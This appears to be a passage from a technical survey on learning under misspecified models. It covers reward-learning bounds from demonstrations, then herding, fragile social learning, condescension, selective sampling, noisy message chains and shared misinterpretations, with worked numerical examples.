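If transitions are deterministic, the learner's largest shortfall in the available environments after N demonstrations is at most of order d²/N, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of independent aspects of the reward that those environments can reveal. Random transitions can make the bound larger. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. If the learner kept using the environments in turn, the number of environments would replace one of the two factors of d in the bound. With 100 environments and d = 10, the learner would need ten times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. In other environments, a further error can remain if good behaviour depends on something that none of the available environments reveals.

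In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that used the mazes in turn did after 100. The version that skipped the phase often chose mazes with no route to any goal, which the earlier method avoids as uninformative. Under the maximum causal entropy model, a demonstrator who can't reach a goal moves at random, so the learner infers that all reachable cells are equally good. A real person might search methodically or give up, and the learner could then mistake a search pattern for a preference.

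Villin and colleagues also consider demonstrators who are more or less random than the learner assumes. Let η be the assumed rationality parameter and η_E the true one, with larger values meaning less randomness. Behaviour depends only on the product of this parameter and the reward, so the learner infers the true reward multiplied by η_E/η. Up to constant factors, the learner's shortfall is then at most the usual error, which shrinks with more data, plus a bias of at most

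(η_E/η − 1)² × C,

where C depends on how strongly the reward affects behaviour in the available environments. Halving the mismatch cuts this bound to a quarter, but no amount of data removes the bias.

This misspecification is fairly mild because the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly. The bias arises because Villin and colleagues count entropy as part of the value, so a learner with the wrong reward scale acts too randomly or too predictably. A learner that ignored the entropy bonus when choosing its own policy would avoid this error.

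The guarantee also covers only very small mismatches. In a ten-step task with η = 1, and with feature vectors and reward weights of length 1, it applies only if η_E differs from η by less than 1 per cent. It covers more general errors only if a single reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every available environment. A demonstrator who overlooks an open door in one maze but not in another may not meet this condition, and the guarantee then places no limit on how wrong the inferred reward could be.

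## Learning from others who are themselves learning from others

The partners in the last section knew the goal, so their behaviour was direct evidence about it. But the people a learner watches are often guessing too. A diner who picks the busier of two restaurants may be following other diners who picked it for the same reason. Economists call this kind of learning social learning. If people misjudge how others reach their decisions, a whole population can become certain of something false.

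### How herds form

Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch introduced the standard model in 1992. In it, people choose one after another between two options, one of which is better. Each person sees a private signal about which is better and every earlier choice, but not the signals behind those choices.

Suppose each diner's signal is right 70 per cent of the time, and a diner whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal. The first diner follows her signal. If the second picks the same restaurant, the third has two signals in its favour and at most one against, so he joins them whatever his own signal. The fourth diner learns nothing from the third's choice, so she is in the same position as he was. If the first two diners choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. A herd forms as soon as one restaurant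 leads by two, and the probability that it forms on the worse restaurant is 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16 per cent, whereas a hundred diners who pooled their signals would almost never choose the worse one.

Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that wrong herds always end if signals can be arbitrarily strong, because somebody eventually receives one strong enough to break with the crowd. Even then, people may never be sure that the crowd is right. Huang (2026), in *Learning About Informativeness*, considers people who don't know whether their signals contain any information. Informative signals follow a bell curve with a variance of one, centred on +1 or −1 depending on which option is better, and worthless signals follow a bell curve centred on zero. If worthless signals vary less than informative ones, they are rarely extreme enough to break a herd, so a herd can form even when nobody has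 any information. When the signals are informative, everyone eventually chooses correctly, but they may remain unsure that they have. If worthless signals vary more, they keep leading people to break with the crowd, and an observer can eventually tell that the signals are worthless.

### A small error about other people's tastes

*Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) studies what happens when people are slightly wrong about how others decide. In the model, a large population wants to know the state ω, which can be any number in a range and might represent the quality of a product. Each person receives one private signal at the start. In every period, each person decides whether to buy and then sees the decision of one other person chosen at random. Nobody finds out along the way how good their own decisions were, as with a food whose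 health effects take decades to appear.

People also differ in taste, and those with a strong enough taste for the product buy it. Let F be the true distribution of tastes and F̂ the distribution that everyone believes is correct. If F̂ = F, everyone eventually learns ω. But Frick and colleagues prove that for any F, any state ω̂ and any ε > 0, there is an F̂ within ε of F under which almost everyone becomes certain that the state is ω̂, whatever the true state is.

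For example, suppose a product's quality lies between 0 and 1. Twenty-six per cent of people always buy it (perhaps because the manufacturer pays them), 24 per cent never buy it, and a fraction ω of the rest buy it if they believe that its quality is ω. The share of buyers is then 0.26 + 0.5ω. Everyone wrongly thinks that 25 per cent always buy and 25 per cent never do, so they expect a share of 0.25 + 0.5ω.

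Frick and colleagues explain their result with a simplified model in which everyone sees the whole population's decisions and judges quality by the latest period. If people believe that quality is 0.4, they expect 45 per cent to buy, but 46 per cent do, so they raise their estimate to 0.42. In the next period 47 per cent buy, and the estimate rises to 0.44. This continues until everyone is certain that quality is 1, even if it is really 0.

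The same error would do little harm to someone watching buyers who knew the true quality. That person's estimate would be 0.02 too high and would stay there. In the population, purchases depend on quality only through people's beliefs about it, so after the initial signals nothing pulls those beliefs back towards the truth. Frick and colleagues describe learning as "decoupled" from the true state. Unless beliefs end up at one end of the range, they can settle only on a state ω̂ that satisfies

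F̂(θ*(ω̂)) = F(θ*(ω̂)),

where θ*(ω̂) is the taste of someone who would be indifferent about buying at quality ω̂. The true state does not appear in this equation. If F̂ = F, every state satisfies it, and the initial signals lead people to the right one. If F̂ is even slightly wrong, perhaps only one state does.

If people underestimate how much tastes vary, their beliefs can converge to the same point whatever the true quality. For example, if 27 per cent of people always buy and 27 per cent never do, but everyone thinks both figures are 25 per cent, beliefs converge to 0.5. At that point people expect half the population to buy, and half does, so they have no reason to doubt their model. If they instead overestimate how much tastes vary, their beliefs move towards one end of the range or the other.

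These results hold in the long run, which can be extremely long when the error is tiny. In the full model, people judge by everything they have seen, so each new period affects their judgement less. In the example with 26 per cent committed buyers, the average share of buyers that people have seen rises by only about 0.01/t in period t. The elapsed time must therefore grow about 150-fold for the estimate of quality to rise by 0.1. If people underestimated the share of committed buyers by ten percentage points instead of one, the elapsed time would have to grow only about 1.6-fold for the same rise. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that at any fixed date a small enough error has only a small effect.

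Small errors also do less harm when people consider fewer possible answers. If quality can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, people who believe it is 0.5 expect 50 per cent to buy and see 51 per cent. They keep their belief, because they would expect 75 per cent if quality were 1. Frick and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors are harmless for any finite list of states, but that the size of error people can tolerate shrinks to zero as the list becomes finer. A consumer agency might therefore do better to publish vague ratings than exact ones.

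If a few people know the true distribution of tastes and exactly how many others are mistaken about it, they learn the truth, and their purchases keep everyone else approximately right. But if these few people are even slightly wrong about how many others are mistaken, the whole population can again become certain of the same false state.

### What keeps beliefs tied to the truth

Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, reach the opposite conclusion about small errors. In their model, people choose one after another, and the world is in one of two possible states. People may misread their own signals, misjudge others' preferences, or misunderstand how others interpret evidence. Bohren and Hauser prove that if everyone's model is close enough to correct, everyone learns the true state with probability one.

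The crucial assumption is that some people act only on their own signals and everyone else knows such people exist. These people's choices still depend directly on the truth, however confident the rest of the population becomes. Migrow (2023), in *Strategic Observational Learning*, likewise attributes the robustness to the absence of decoupled learning. Frick and colleagues report that sequential learning is fragile even with finitely many states if nobody acts independently and there is no continuing source of outside information, so having only two states does not by itself make learning robust.

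In the example with 26 per cent committed buyers, suppose that a fraction a of people ignore everyone else and that their private information is right on average. The population's estimate then settles at about 0.02/a above the true quality, capped at 1. If 20 per cent of people act independently, the estimate is 0.1 too high. If only 2 per cent do, it reaches 1 whatever the true quality. For any given share of independent people, a small enough error about tastes does little damage. But any error, however small, does severe damage if too few people act independently. Frick and colleagues find the same pattern when everyone keeps receiving new but very weak private signals.

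Bohren and Hauser also show how to work out the effects of larger errors. They imagine a population that is almost certain of one state, and calculate whether the next action will on average make it more or less certain. In one of their examples, the true state is L, but everyone unknowingly reads evidence as more favourable to state R than it is. Suppose that half the people act independently, and that a signal giving R a true probability of s has density 2s in state R and 2(1 − s) in state L. People still learn the truth if they read evenly balanced evidence as less than about 66 per cent in favour of R. Between 66 and 69 per cent, their beliefs never settle, and above 69 per cent they become certain of R.

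### Underrating other people's information

Some errors make a population learn better. Suppose each diner knows which earlier diners acted on their own signals, but thinks those diners' signals are right 60 per cent of the time when the true figure is 70. Two earlier choices then count for slightly less than the diner's own signal, so a herd forms only when one restaurant leads by three. The chance that it forms on the worse restaurant falls from 16 to 7 per cent. A third diner whose signal disagrees with the first two choices would do better to join them, but by following her signal she gives later diners more information. If everyone thought that other people's signals were worthless, no herd would form and 30 per cent of diners would go on choosing wrongly.

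*The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for signals that can be arbitrarily strong. In its model, the chance of getting a signal that puts one option's probability of being right below q is proportional to q^α for small q. A larger α means very strong signals are rarer. Everyone interprets their own signal correctly but thinks that other people's signals have exponent α̃. People are condescending if α̃ is greater than α.

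The result depends on how easily herds break. As a herd grows to n people, the probability that observers give to its being wrong falls roughly like n^(−1/α̃). The next person breaks away only if their signal outweighs this confidence. The chance of such a signal is roughly proportional to n^(−α/α̃) if the herd is wrong and n^(−(α + 1)/α̃) if it is right. A herd can last forever only if these chances add up to a finite total, which requires them to fall faster than 1/n. With α = 2, the possibilities include:

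| What people think α is for others | Chance of breaking a wrong herd | Chance of breaking a right herd | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (overrating others) | n^(−1.33) | n^(−2) | Wrong herds can last |
| 2.5 (slightly underrating them) | n^(−0.8) | n^(−1.2) | Only right herds last |
| 3.5 (greatly underrating them) | n^(−0.57) | n^(−0.86) | No herd lasts |

Arieli and colleagues prove that, when α̃ differs from α, the expected number of wrong choices is finite exactly when α̃ − α is between 0 and 1. People with correct beliefs can do worse than this, since when α̃ = α = 2 the expected number of wrong choices is infinite, even though every wrong herd eventually ends.

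People seem to underrate what they learn from others. Arieli and colleagues cite Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-analysis of 13 social learning experiments, which found that participants gave others' choices less weight than would have maximised their own payoffs. They also cite a 2021 study by Duffy and colleagues in which many people gave too little weight to their private information and many gave too much. These experiments are evidence that people err in this direction, but they do not show whether the error is mild enough to help, because the theorem depends on what people believe about very rare, very strong signals, which can't be inferred from an average weight.

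People may underweight what others have learned for reasons other than doubts about its quality. In laboratory experiments by Conlon, Mani and colleagues, participants drew balls from an urn and guessed what colours it contained. Their guesses responded much less to a teammate's draws than to their own, even when the experimenter told them exactly what the teammate had drawn or they watched the teammate draw.

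### Missing choices and garbled messages

A learner may also see a biased sample of earlier choices. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, shows that people can correct for this if they know how the sample was selected. If a website displays 80 per cent of purchases and 20 per cent of decisions not to buy, then 80 displayed purchases and 30 displayed refusals imply about 100 purchases and 150 refusals. Missing records can also be informative, because if the site displays every purchase, a customer with no record must have decided not to buy. Zhao proves that people who make these corrections eventually choose as well as if they knew the truth, provided that private signals can be strong enough and that the displayed and missing records reveal enough about earlier choices.

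Now suppose that the site omits one purchase in a thousand but everyone thinks it omits none. People will treat every gap as a refusal to buy, and a refusal amid a long run of purchases looks like the choice of someone with very strong evidence against the product. Each customer sees a new sample, so the mistakes recur. Zhao proves that arbitrarily small errors about the selection can prevent learning, so no single margin of error is safe for every selection procedure. For any particular procedure, a small enough error may still be harmless.

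*The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) considers people who pass messages along a chain. Suppose a message says that a food is good or bad for you, the original sources are right, and each person in the chain reverses the message 5 per cent of the time. After 50 people, about 50.26 per cent of messages say "good" if the food is good, and 49.74 per cent if it is bad. But if people turned "bad" into "good" 5.1 per cent of the time, and still turned "good" into "bad" 5 per cent of the time, about 50.25 per cent of messages would say "good" even if the food was bad. A learner who can't rule out either error rate learns almost nothing, however many chains they listen to. This is a problem of partial identifiability, since the learner's model includes the truth, and it leaves the learner ignorant rather than certain of something false.

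### Misinterpretations that spread

People also tell one another how to read the evidence. In *Contagious Misinterpretations*, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) model this with two networks. People use one network to share their beliefs about which hypothesis is true, and the other to share their interpretations, meaning what evidence they think each hypothesis predicts. In each period, everyone takes a weighted geometric mean of their contacts' interpretations, combines their contacts' beliefs in a similar way, and then updates by Bayes' rule on a new private observation.

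Everyone's interpretation converges to a single shared reading, which depends most on the people with the most influence in the interpretation network. Beliefs then concentrate on the hypothesis θ that minimises

Σ_i w_i D(f_i ‖ ℓ_θ),

where f_i is the distribution of evidence that person i sees, w_i is that person's influence in the belief network, and ℓ_θ is the evidence that θ predicts under the shared reading. This is the KL projection again, except that conversation has shaped the model onto which people project the evidence.

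Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides illustrate the model with a population deciding whether a vaccine works by watching hospital admissions. Suppose 80 per cent of people have had the vaccine, but they make up only 60 per cent of severe cases, so the vaccine works. Everyone expects vaccinated people to make up 80 per cent of severe cases if it doesn't work. If it does, moderate people expect 60 per cent and demanding people expect 10 per cent. If people share only beliefs, the population rejects the vaccine when the demanding people have more than about 14 per cent of the influence. If they also share interpretations, the threshold rises to about 35 per cent of the influence over interpretations.

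Sharing interpretations can therefore help or harm. If the demanding people have a quarter of the influence in both networks, sharing only beliefs leads everyone to reject the vaccine. Sharing interpretations as well leads everyone to expect 44 per cent from a working vaccine, which is close enough to 60 for them to accept it. If the demanding people are instead popular commentators with half the influence over interpretations but only a tenth over beliefs, sharing only beliefs leads everyone to accept the vaccine. Sharing interpretations as well leads everyone to expect 29 per cent from a working vaccine and to conclude that this one doesn't work.

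If everyone starts with a correct interpretation of the evidence they see, sharing interpretations can't improve learning, and it can do harm when people see different evidence. For example, doctors in two towns with different vaccination rates should expect different figures from their own hospitals, and a compromise between their expectations may fit neither town. The model assumes that people never check their interpretations against the data. In the vaccine example, anyone who checked would notice that the actual figure is 60 per cent, when they expect 29 per cent if the vaccine works and 80 per cent if it is useless.
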